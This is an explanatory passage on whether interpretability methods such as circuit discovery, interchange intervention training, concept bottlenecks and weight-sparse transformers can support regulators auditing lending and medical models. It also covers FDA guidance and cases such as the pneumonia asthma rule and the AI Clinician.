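All of these tests are limited because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a known mechanism in a network and checking whether a method finds it. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every step is known. InterpBench is a collection of networks trained to follow known circuits, and their weights are more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's are.

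Mueller and colleagues trained an InterpBench-style network on indirect object identification. They score methods on it by the probability that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. A high score can still leave an auditor with a poor diagram. Suppose a network has 30,000 connections, 30 of them in the true circuit, and each of those 30 ranks above 99% of the connections outside the circuit. The method scores 0.99, but about 300 irrelevant connections rank above the true ones.

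Rai and colleagues created a different kind of known answer by mixing two tasks that a network handles in different ways. For Llama-3.1-8B, the tasks were addition and the question about boxes:

| Circuit found on | Recovery on addition | Recovery on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixture produced a single circuit that scored well on both tasks, and its scores gave no sign that it combined two mechanisms. Of its connections, 28% belonged to both of the separate circuits, 15% only to the one for addition, 55% only to the one for boxes, and 2% to neither. If a lender's network treated salaried and self-employed applicants differently, a single circuit for both groups could hide that in the same way. Rai and colleagues propose grouping inputs by which connections matter most for each input, then finding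 a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

A network with random weights provides another check, because it contains no learned mechanism to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper runs a similar test with a randomly initialised BERT and 300 film reviews, and a probe predicts better than chance whether a review is positive. It recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network. An auditor can do this with little effort if the lender provides the network's design.

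### The cost of an exact search

Measuring each connection's exact effect takes two runs per input, or 60 million runs for 30,000 connections and 1,000 inputs. Researchers therefore use approximations that score all the connections in about three passes per input, but these approximations add the noise that Méloux and colleagues measured.

Testing connections one at a time doesn't guarantee finding the smallest circuit that works, because some connections matter only in combination. Searching every possible circuit would mean checking about a billion for a network with 30 connections, and a 91-digit number for one with 300. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the problem are intractable even for simple feed-forward networks, and that some remain intractable even when an approximate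 answer is enough.

These results concern the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to search. They still mean that faster computers alone won't make exact searches possible for large networks. They also mean that an auditor should not assume a reported circuit is the smallest or the only one. Other researchers are trying to attach guarantees to automated searches, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). Guarantees are more realistic for a small credit model than for a language model with billions of weights.

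### Unstated assumptions

A causal model's score supports a claim about the network's mechanism only under certain assumptions, for example that a swap doesn't open a path the network normally leaves unused. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, reviewed 30 papers on the internal mechanisms of networks and found none with a section setting out such assumptions. By their count, 19 to 26 of the papers treated a good score as causal evidence without stating the assumptions this required.

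The review is weaker than its main result suggests. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately rather than at random, so the counts provide little evidence about the field as a whole. The two people who classified the 30 papers read only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could hardly have known whether a paper had such a section. They also often disagreed about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions, with an agreement score of 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A smaller review of ten papers checked the main text and also found no such section, though six of the papers discussed some assumptions.

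Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. A regulator could use the same list to ask the lender to test the assumptions most likely to fail for its network.

### From language tasks to medicine and credit

The failure rates above come from language models, mostly tested on short artificial tasks. None comes from a deployed medical or credit model, where the rate could be higher or lower.

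A loan network may have a few dozen inputs and far fewer connections than even GPT-2 small, which makes exact measurements practical. Its inputs come from a fixed form, so the problem of rephrased prompts largely disappears. But a circuit found on typical applicants might fail on unusual combinations of entries, just as a language model's circuit can fail on unfamiliar templates.

Medicine is also harder because variables such as fluid around the lungs depend on doctors' labels, which are sometimes wrong. If doctors label 90% of scans correctly and their errors are independent, both labels will be right in only 81% of pairs of scans. Even a perfect causal model could therefore appear to fail on up to 19% of swaps. Researchers also cannot find two patients who differ only in the fluid around their lungs, whereas in text they can change one word in a sentence and leave the rest alone.

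Failure rates also depend on the choice of tasks. Researchers usually study tasks that a network already performs well, because a circuit for something the network can't do would mean little. Mueller et al. and Rai et al. both do this. But a regulator is often most interested in the cases the policy gets wrong, where it may use different mechanisms. An auditor therefore has to measure failure rates on the policy itself and include its wrong decisions in the test.

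## Training a network to follow a stated causal model

Extraction means searching for a causal model inside a finished network. A developer can instead write the causal model first and train a network to follow it, or use a model that people can read as it stands. Either approach could spare an auditor the search for variables, provided the finished network actually follows the stated model.

### Interchange intervention training

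Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions to train a network instead of testing it. Before training, the developer assigns each variable of the causal model to particular units. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Perform an interchange intervention on one variable, copying the activity of its units from a run on a source input into a run on a base input.
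2. Make the same swap in the causal model. Its output is the target for the network.
3. Calculate the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the target.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss. The weights that feed the swapped units receive two corrections, one through each run.

In symbols, the total loss over pairs of a base b and a source s is

Σ Loss(C(b, V from s), N(b, units for V from s))

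where C is the causal model, N the network and V the swapped variable. If the loss is zero for every possible pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

The smallest example in the paper is a network that outputs "true" only if both of its inputs are true. Let the inputs be "affordable" and "clean record", each 1 or 0:

h₁ = 0.45 × affordable + 0.05 × clean record

h₂ = 0.05 × affordable + 0.50 × clean record

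The network approves if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1. It makes the right decision for all four kinds of applicant but fails 6 of the 32 possible swaps. In one failed swap, h₁ = 0.45 comes from a source applicant who can afford the loan but has a past default, and h₂ = 0.50 comes from a base applicant who has a clean record but can't afford the loan. The total is 0.95, so the network refuses, although the rule requires approval. One training update on this pair raises the two large weights and lowers the threshold to 0.95. The total for the same swap is then 1.08, and the network passes all 32 swaps.

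A lender with a complete rule for its application form doesn't need a network, because it can run the rule. The method is more useful when the causal model leaves a difficult step to the network, such as recognising a handwritten digit. In the researchers' main image test, each input is a grid of four digits, and the one at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The causal model has a variable for each digit. During training, the researchers left certain digits out of certain positions (there was never a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, for instance). They then tested the network on the missing combinations.

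| Training method | Correct answers, training | Correct answers, test | IIA, training | IIA, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1% | 0.0% | 88.8% | 20.6% |
| Ordinary, with extra images made by exchanging digits | 99.4% | 90.9% | 98.9% | 92.0% |
| Swaps within the same position | 99.4% | 0.1% | 99.5% | 16.9% |
| Swaps within and between positions | 99.6% | 93.9% | 99.0% | 94.9% |

### Swaps outside the training data

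The network trained on same-position swaps matched the causal model almost perfectly on the training data but hardly followed it on the test data. No source image had a 2 at the top right, so nothing in training determined what the network would do with one. Swaps between positions provided such cases by copying a 2 from the bottom left into the top-right variable. This worked because the researchers knew all four variables were of the same kind, and because the test data differed from the training data in just this way. To do the same, a lender would have to foresee how next year's applicants will differ from last year's.

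Results were weaker on a harder task, in which a network had to carry out written commands in a grid world, such as walking to a small red circle. The best version combined swaps with direct training to predict the variables. It got 74.8% of commands right when they involved new combinations of size and other attributes, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. When the commands required action sequences of unfamiliar length, it got 25.8% right, and its IIA was only 8.5%.

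Accurate answers on new data don't prove that a network follows the causal model. On a task about whether one sentence implies another, a network trained with extra examples answered perfectly but had a very low IIA. Training with swaps brought both answer accuracy and IIA close to 100%.

Stating the model in advance has one clear advantage over extraction because the developer fixes the alignment map before training, so nobody can get a high score by searching through more and more flexible maps. But the swaps can still create activity that no applicant produces, such as h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.50, and a large network might learn to handle such states separately from ordinary applications. An auditor would therefore still need to test the network before accepting the developer's diagram.

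Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, apply the same loss without changing the policy. They freeze a classifier and train a language model to write a sentence explaining each decision. A copy of the classifier's final layers must recover the decision from the language model's output and respond to swaps as the original does. This requirement constrains the copy more than it constrains what the words mean. The language model learned their meaning from explanations written by people, so a sentence could sound right and still misdescribe the decision.

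### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and the second computes the decision from those concepts alone. A model that reads X-rays might predict "bone spurs", and a doctor who disagrees can change that value and see whether the diagnosis changes. The developer has already labelled the variables, so an auditor doesn't have to find them.

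However, the labels can be misleading. A "hard" model passes on each concept as yes or no, while a "soft" one passes on a number such as a probability. Suppose a lender's soft model gives "affordable" a value of 0.97 for people from the North district who can afford the loan and 0.90 for people from the South district who can. Both values count as "yes", so the concept is perfectly accurate. But if the second stage approves only values above 0.95, the lender is deciding by district. Researchers use the term "leakage" when a named concept carries information that its name does not reveal.

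*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may learn to encode that information in the value for grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread too.

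They measure leakage for each concept as

max(0, (I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)) / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c is its true value and y is the correct decision. I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about y. The score is above zero if the predicted concept carries more information about the decision than its true value does.

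A model can predict concepts and decisions accurately yet decide poorly when given the true concepts. Parisini and colleagues compared two soft models that both scored 1.000 for concepts and for decisions on an artificial image task. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, while the other fell 67 percentage points short of the accuracy that the true concepts allow. The second model's training had put a tenth as much weight on learning the concepts as the first's.

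Hard concepts largely prevent leakage, but they can be expensive. Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026), in *CBM-Bench*, compared three hard and three soft models with an ordinary network on three sets of images:

| Images | Hard models | Soft models | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species (CUB) | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |

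The bottleneck barely reduces accuracy on birds, where the concept list is detailed. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a model given the true value of every concept classifies about 12% of images correctly. The soft models' 71% to 75% accuracy must therefore come mostly from information beyond the yes-or-no concepts that an inspector would read.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. On this view, some leakage is benign as long as training also rewards the model for deciding correctly when a person has set all the concepts. This is a reasonable defence of the model as a tool for doctors, but it helps a regulator less. A regulator needs to know what information is leaking, which in a lender's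 model could be the applicant's district.

A low leakage score does not guarantee that a network uses its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for three others. That design scored low because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so the concepts did not have to encode extra information.

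Concept predictions can also rest on the wrong evidence. Alshami and colleagues used three methods to estimate which pixels mattered for each concept. On Pascal-Part, only 5% to 10% of the weight fell on the part the concept named. The parts are small and the methods imprecise, but a second test supports the same conclusion. When bird images showed a species with one attribute changed, the models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases. They seem to have memorised which attributes go with which species, much as a lender's model might infer "affordable" from a district.

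### Weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make networks readable without choosing the variables in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the share they kept to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

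The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, holding every other unit at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. One circuit, with 12 nodes and nine connections, determines whether to close quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects the opening quotation mark, another registers which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text.

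Another circuit tracks how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. An auditor would hope to use a causal model to predict failures from the mechanism, but each circuit that Gao and colleagues interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day.

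Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser makes it less capable. Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge.

A small circuit may also misdescribe the model. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then applied the same search to a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. In another test, the sentences used for the search always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could find the right pronoun from either name. Many searches returned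 a circuit that used the wrong name and failed when both people were the same sex, although the full model got 81% of those sentences right. The replication attributes these failures to the search and leaves open whether sparse training itself is sound.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied weights without choosing tasks. They asked a language model to describe when each weight matters and tested the description on new text. The descriptions passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary ones. Sparsity helps a great deal, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works.

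Later researchers have looked for methods that need less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits how many units are active instead of how many weights are nonzero. In each layer, only eight of 8,192 MLP units are active for any one token. A median of 12 units was enough to reproduce individual predictions, but the model has five layers and generates only children's stories.

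Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix in an already trained network as the product of two sparse matrices. This would suit an auditor who can't ask for a new model. The researchers have replaced all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, but only one matrix in a model with 27 billion weights.

Deleting weights from a trained network is not enough to simplify it. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and retrained it to recover accuracy. The circuit for recognising one class took up about 11,000 of the original network's 74,160 nodes (15%). The circuits in the sparser networks were slightly larger.

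### The argument for interpretable models

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should not rely on explained black boxes at all. Her argument has three main premises:

1. People need to be able to check how a model reaches a high-stakes decision. Doctors caught a dangerous rule about asthma in a pneumonia model, for example, because they could read it.
2. A separate explanation of a black box must be wrong in some cases. If it were right in every case, it could replace the black box.
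3. When the inputs are meaningful entries in a table, such as income or blood pressure, a readable model can usually predict about as well. Interpretable credit scores are a standard example.

A black box with an explanation therefore makes decisions harder to check and gains little or no accuracy. For this reason, Rudin proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well.

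The second premise is strong when the lender's policy takes its inputs from a form. If the two-line loan rule matches the network on every application, the lender can use the rule instead. The premise is weaker when the network also has to interpret raw material. If a network judges affordability from scanned bank statements, the rule "approve if affordable and no past default" could describe its last step perfectly but couldn't replace it, because the rule can't determine affordability from a bank statement. A causal abstraction can be correct about the variables it includes and still leave out how the network computes them from its input.

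The third premise concerns tabular data, and the evidence from images and text is less favourable. On Pascal-Part, the best hard bottleneck was 19 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The soft bottlenecks were six to nine points less accurate, but they leaked. For text, the sparse models need at least 100 times as much computation. These gaps limit the scope of Rudin's proposal but do not refute it, since it applies only where a readable model does equally well. However, a lender that never tries to build such a model can always say that none exists, so a regulator who accepts the argument would need to make the lender show that it tried.

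Rudin's proposal also assumes that whoever makes the decisions can choose the model's design. A hospital or lender that buys access to a general-purpose language model can't retrain it to pass swap tests or have sparse weights. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) suggests that buyers write such requirements into their contracts, while accepting that the constraints trade off against a model's capacity. Few suppliers would agree to weight sparsity at its present cost.

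A buyer can still restrict what the general-purpose model does. A lender could ask it only whether an applicant's bank statements show that they can afford the loan, accept only yes or no, and apply the two-line rule itself. Anyone could then check the rule, and a yes-or-no answer can carry little other information. But an auditor would still need to test how the model judges affordability, because it could answer "no" more often for people from South.

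## Use in medical audits

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and much medical software legally counts as one. Software that advises clinicians can avoid this review if, among other conditions, the clinicians can check the basis of its advice. An extracted model might help a developer meet that condition. For software that needs review, the FDA relies mainly on performance tests.

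### Software that clinicians can check

The exemption comes from a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document from January, explains its four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information about a patient, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
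3. It makes recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

To meet the review condition, the FDA recommends that developers list the inputs and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends that the software show relevant facts about the patient and any missing data. These recommendations apply however complex or secret the software is.

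One of the guidance's examples is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have time to consider its advice. It still fails the review condition because doctors can't tell which parts of the patient's record it considers, whether the training and test data were independent, or which key variables influenced a recommendation. An extracted model could supply the key variables, but the developer would still have to disclose the details of the data.

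An extracted model wouldn't help a network that reads scans qualify for the exemption, because software that analyses images is excluded however well its results are explained. Nor would it help software that advises on urgent decisions. The FDA reasons that clinicians won't have time to review the basis of urgent advice, and that they are more likely to over-rely on software when they are rushed. It therefore treats a program that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as a device. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not clarified when a decision counts as time-critical.

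The January guidance is more permissive than the 2022 version. According to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, software can now escape regulation even if it gives a single recommendation, and so can some risk scores. This makes it more important that the explanation shown to clinicians reflects how the software actually reached its output. If a surrogate model attributed a risk estimate to blood pressure when the network had based it on the patient's clinic, a doctor would check the blood pressure, find the reasoning sensible and accept the advice. The FDA suggests usability testing in some cases. This could show that doctors understand the explanation, but not that it describes how the network works. If the FDA accepted the explanation as adequate, the software would escape the review that might have exposed the problem.

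### What the FDA asks about devices

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) contains the most detailed recommendations for AI software that counts as a device. It was still a draft in October 2026. That month, the agency made finalising it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

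The draft recommends that developers describe each model's inputs, outputs, architecture, features and parameters in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent. This description would give the agency something close to the trivial causal model of a network, in which every unit is a variable. It would not show a reviewer which medical concepts the network uses.

The FDA warns that a model may learn to use a patient's demographic group, or something correlated with it, because one group happened to have more disease in the training data. The agency notes that this is particularly hard to detect when people can't understand the model's variables. An extracted model is meant to solve this problem, but the FDA recommends better test data instead. It asks for separate results for subgroups of patients and suggests that data from at least three geographically diverse US sites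 may be appropriate. Subgroup results can reveal that a device works badly for older women, for example, but only if someone examines that group. An extracted model could help a reviewer decide which groups to examine.

In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither guidance nor a policy proposal. It considers assessing these devices in roughly the way that medicine assesses doctors. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), an account by a consultancy that advises device makers, describes two stages:

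- **Benchmarking.** The developer tests the finished device on up to ten elements, depending on its use and risk. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency. Four concern clinical skill, two concern how well the device copes with varied inputs and patients, and one concerns acting autonomously.
- **Clinical confirmation.** The developer then chooses among five approaches of increasing rigour. These are tests on past patients, silent use alongside real care, consultations with actors, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study.

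None of the ten elements concerns how the device reaches its answers. The reasoning is that nobody tests doctors on every situation they might meet either. However, examiners know a lot about how people who pass medical exams think, and they can't assume that a network with the same score reaches its answers the same way.

The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, observes that the agency has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. She also criticises the FDA's paper for not discussing how developers should set the design requirements that should determine a test's pass mark. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

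Many of these devices will run on another company's general-purpose model. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a voluntary file that the company could use to give the FDA information about its model. Innolitics lists the model's architecture, the origin of its training data and its known failures in healthcare among the contents. Evidence about internal mechanisms would fit in this file, since the device maker may not have access to the weights. But the FDA acknowledges that model companies have little incentive to disclose anything.

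### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers on a large US project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. The researchers nevertheless decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

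The warning came from a different model, made up of readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to treat at home would have sent away people in serious danger.

Suppose that 5% of the asthma patients in the records died, and that 20% would have died at home:

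P(death | asthma, usual care) = 0.05

P(death | asthma, do(treated at home)) = 0.20

A network trained on the records learns the 5%. An extracted model in which asthma lowers the predicted risk would then be faithful, because changing the asthma entry to "yes" lowers the network's output. The extracted model could pass every interchange intervention and still be dangerously wrong as a guide to treatment. An inspector needs to know both that the network lowers its predicted risk for patients with asthma and that asthma patients treated at home are in greater danger. The second fact has to come from medical knowledge or a study of patients.

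Whether the prediction is a mistake depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under their usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone wants to know what will happen without that care.

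The researchers could have corrected the asthma problem in the networks, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried because they didn't know what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received more intensive care, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients, with 46 features for each. They used a readable model that adds up separate contributions from single features and from pairs of features:

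g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

Here y is whether the patient died, g is a fixed function that converts the probability into a score, and each f is a curve or heat map that a doctor can inspect. The model had 56 such terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees, and 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because those patients also received earlier or more aggressive care.

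According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the readable rules from the 1990s contained nothing about chest pain or heart disease, although the researchers believe the neural network had also learned patterns involving both. An auditor who treated the rules as a full account of the network would have fixed the asthma pattern and missed the others. The researchers inferred what the networks had learned from models trained on the same data. An auditor with access to a network could test for each pattern directly by changing the entry for asthma or chest pain and running the network again. A readable model is useful here mainly because it suggests which entries to change.

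For 91% of the patients, the recorded heart rate was zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The "heart rate" variable was therefore partly a record of a clinician's judgement, and an inspector who saw only its name and curve could easily misinterpret it.

Caruana and colleagues could repair their model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. With a neural network, deleting the asthma input and retraining might not be enough, because the network could recover much of that information from wheezing. Any repair may also make a model look slightly less accurate on the hospital's records, where asthma patients did survive more often.

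### The AI Clinician

A treatment policy learned from records can have the same fault. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with fluids and with vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy that recommends doses of both. They built it from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions:

1. They used 48 variables to sort patients' conditions into 750 states.
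2. They divided the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gave 25 possible actions.
3. For each state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state over the next four hours.
4. They calculated which action in each state led to the best expected outcome, with a reward for survival and a penalty for death.

Nobody has to extract a causal model from this policy, because it is a table with one recommendation for each state. Its world model is also a table, made from the counts. The difficulty is that the counts give

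P(next state | state, dose)

whereas a doctor needs

P(next state | state, do(dose))

The two are equal only if the 750 states capture everything that affected both the doctors' choice of dose and the patients' recovery. If doctors gave higher doses to patients who looked sicker in ways the records don't show, the table will make those doses look worse than they are.

In 2018, Gottesman and colleagues found that a learned policy recommended very little treatment for some of the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat such patients aggressively and many die anyway, so a rarely tried alternative can look better than it is.

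Komorowski and colleagues also checked their policy on about 79,000 admissions to other hospitals. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched those the policy recommended. This is weak evidence that the recommended doses are better, because doctors' doses may differ from them most often when a patient is unusually ill.

A more formal check estimates how patients would have done under the policy by giving each past patient a weight:

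weight = Π π(dose | state) / μ(dose | state)

Here π is the probability that the policy would choose the dose the patient received, μ is the probability that doctors would, and the product runs over all the four-hour periods. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, and their choices in different periods are independent, only one patient in 262,144 will match the policy in all 18 periods. The few patients who match or nearly match dominate the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues warned that such estimates can depend on a very small part of the data.

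A doctor who reads the policy's table can object to a strange recommendation before anyone follows it. But complete access to both the policy and its world model didn't settle whether the AI Clinician would save lives.

### Mechanisms in clinical language models

Researchers have begun to look for the mechanisms by which language models answer medical questions. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name the one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and it answered "visual disturbances".

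That question makes sense if the doctor suspects pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention pre-eclampsia, but the attribution graph contained features for it. These received input from the features for the woman's symptoms and fed into features for further signs of the condition, including visual disturbances. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a problem with the gallbladder or bile ducts.

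The intervention is good evidence that the model used an unstated diagnosis on this prompt. A doctor could also understand the explanation and disagree with it. But this was a textbook case that the model got right, and the method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for representations of patients' gender and race in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open language model. They asked it for short descriptions of imaginary patients, 1,000 for each disease. In these descriptions, 98% of the sarcoidosis patients and 94% of the multiple sclerosis patients were female, compared with about 64% and 76% of real patients in US studies.

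To find where the model represented gender, the researchers ran it on the sentence "The patient is Male" and copied the activity for "Male" from one MLP layer into the run that described a patient. The copy had the most effect at layer 18, on the last part of the disease's name. It didn't change the patient's gender at its natural strength, but at twice that strength or more it made every patient male, and the text remained fluent. Activity copied from "prostate" in "prostate cancer" also worked, and at five times its natural strength it changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences about jobs such as nursing.

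Race was harder to change than gender. Copying activity into one layer had less effect, even when the researchers amplified that activity. Copying into up to 11 neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that the model spreads information about race more widely.

These results show that the researchers could control gender from one place in the network. They are weaker evidence that the model itself uses that place to decide a patient's gender, because amplifying the copied activity makes the swap more likely to work through a path the network doesn't normally use.

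The part of the study closest to an audit concerned depression. Ahsan and colleagues took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, left out any that mentioned depression, and replaced words such as "she" and "female" with "patient". They then copied in activity for "male" or "female" and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The measure was the difference between the two sets of answers:

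Δ = (1/N) Σ (risk if female − risk if male)

Each risk is 1 if the model answers yes and 0 if it answers no. They report that the intervention did influence the predictions.

An auditor could more simply write "male" or "female" in the summary. The researchers reply that language models can have biases that don't appear when a prompt states the patient's group. Models can also infer a patient's race from notes that never mention it. These are good reasons to test the internal activity as well, but an auditor should compare the results of both tests. If only the amplified swap changes the prediction, the effect may come from the swap itself.

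A confirmed effect of gender would not by itself mean the model is faulty, because doctors do diagnose depression more often in women. The regulator would have to decide whether the model reflects a real difference in risk or a difference in who receives a diagnosis. This is the same as the asthma problem, and the regulator can't resolve it by examining the model's internal activity.

### Validation against explanation

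In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that patients are better protected by thorough validation than by explanations. Their case runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors hope that an explanation will tell them whether to trust a particular output.
2. Current explanations can't do this reliably. A heat map may show that a network relied on one part of a lung, but not whether it detected pneumonia there or something irrelevant. Doctors tend to fill the gap with whatever they would have looked for themselves.
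3. Medicine already uses drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work.

Regulators should therefore concentrate on testing AI systems in varied groups of patients. The FDA's competency-based approach is broadly in this spirit.

The second premise is most convincing as an objection to heat maps. Researchers who test a causal abstraction intervene on the network, which gives them stronger evidence than a heat map does, though these tests can also mislead. Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanation methods can help developers and auditors examine a system as a whole. They mainly object to explanations shown to a doctor alongside a single result, so their argument does not rule out the use of an extracted model by a regulator.

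The comparison with drugs is less convincing because a drug has the same chemistry in every hospital, while a network may depend on how one hospital records heart rates. The FDA suggests that AI devices may be more sensitive than traditional devices to quirks in their data.

Defenders of explanation reply that trials miss rare failures. If a device has a probability p of failing on each patient, the chance of seeing no failures in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. A device with no failures in a trial of 3,000 patients could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about one in 1,000, or 1,000 failures among a million patients. The limit is higher for smaller groups. If 240 of the 3,000 patients had asthma, the failure rate among them could, by the same calculation, be as high as 1.25%.

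Testing the network on past patients, or running it alongside real care without using its output, would miss the asthma problem however many patients were included. In both cases, people with asthma still go to intensive care and mostly survive, so the network's low risk estimates look accurate. Clinicians who reviewed the cases would probably object to those estimates, and so might an examiner who thought to have an actor play a patient with asthma. A prospective study in which the network decided whom to admit could reveal the error, but only by sending home patients who needed intensive care. Monitoring the network after sale could lead to the same harm.

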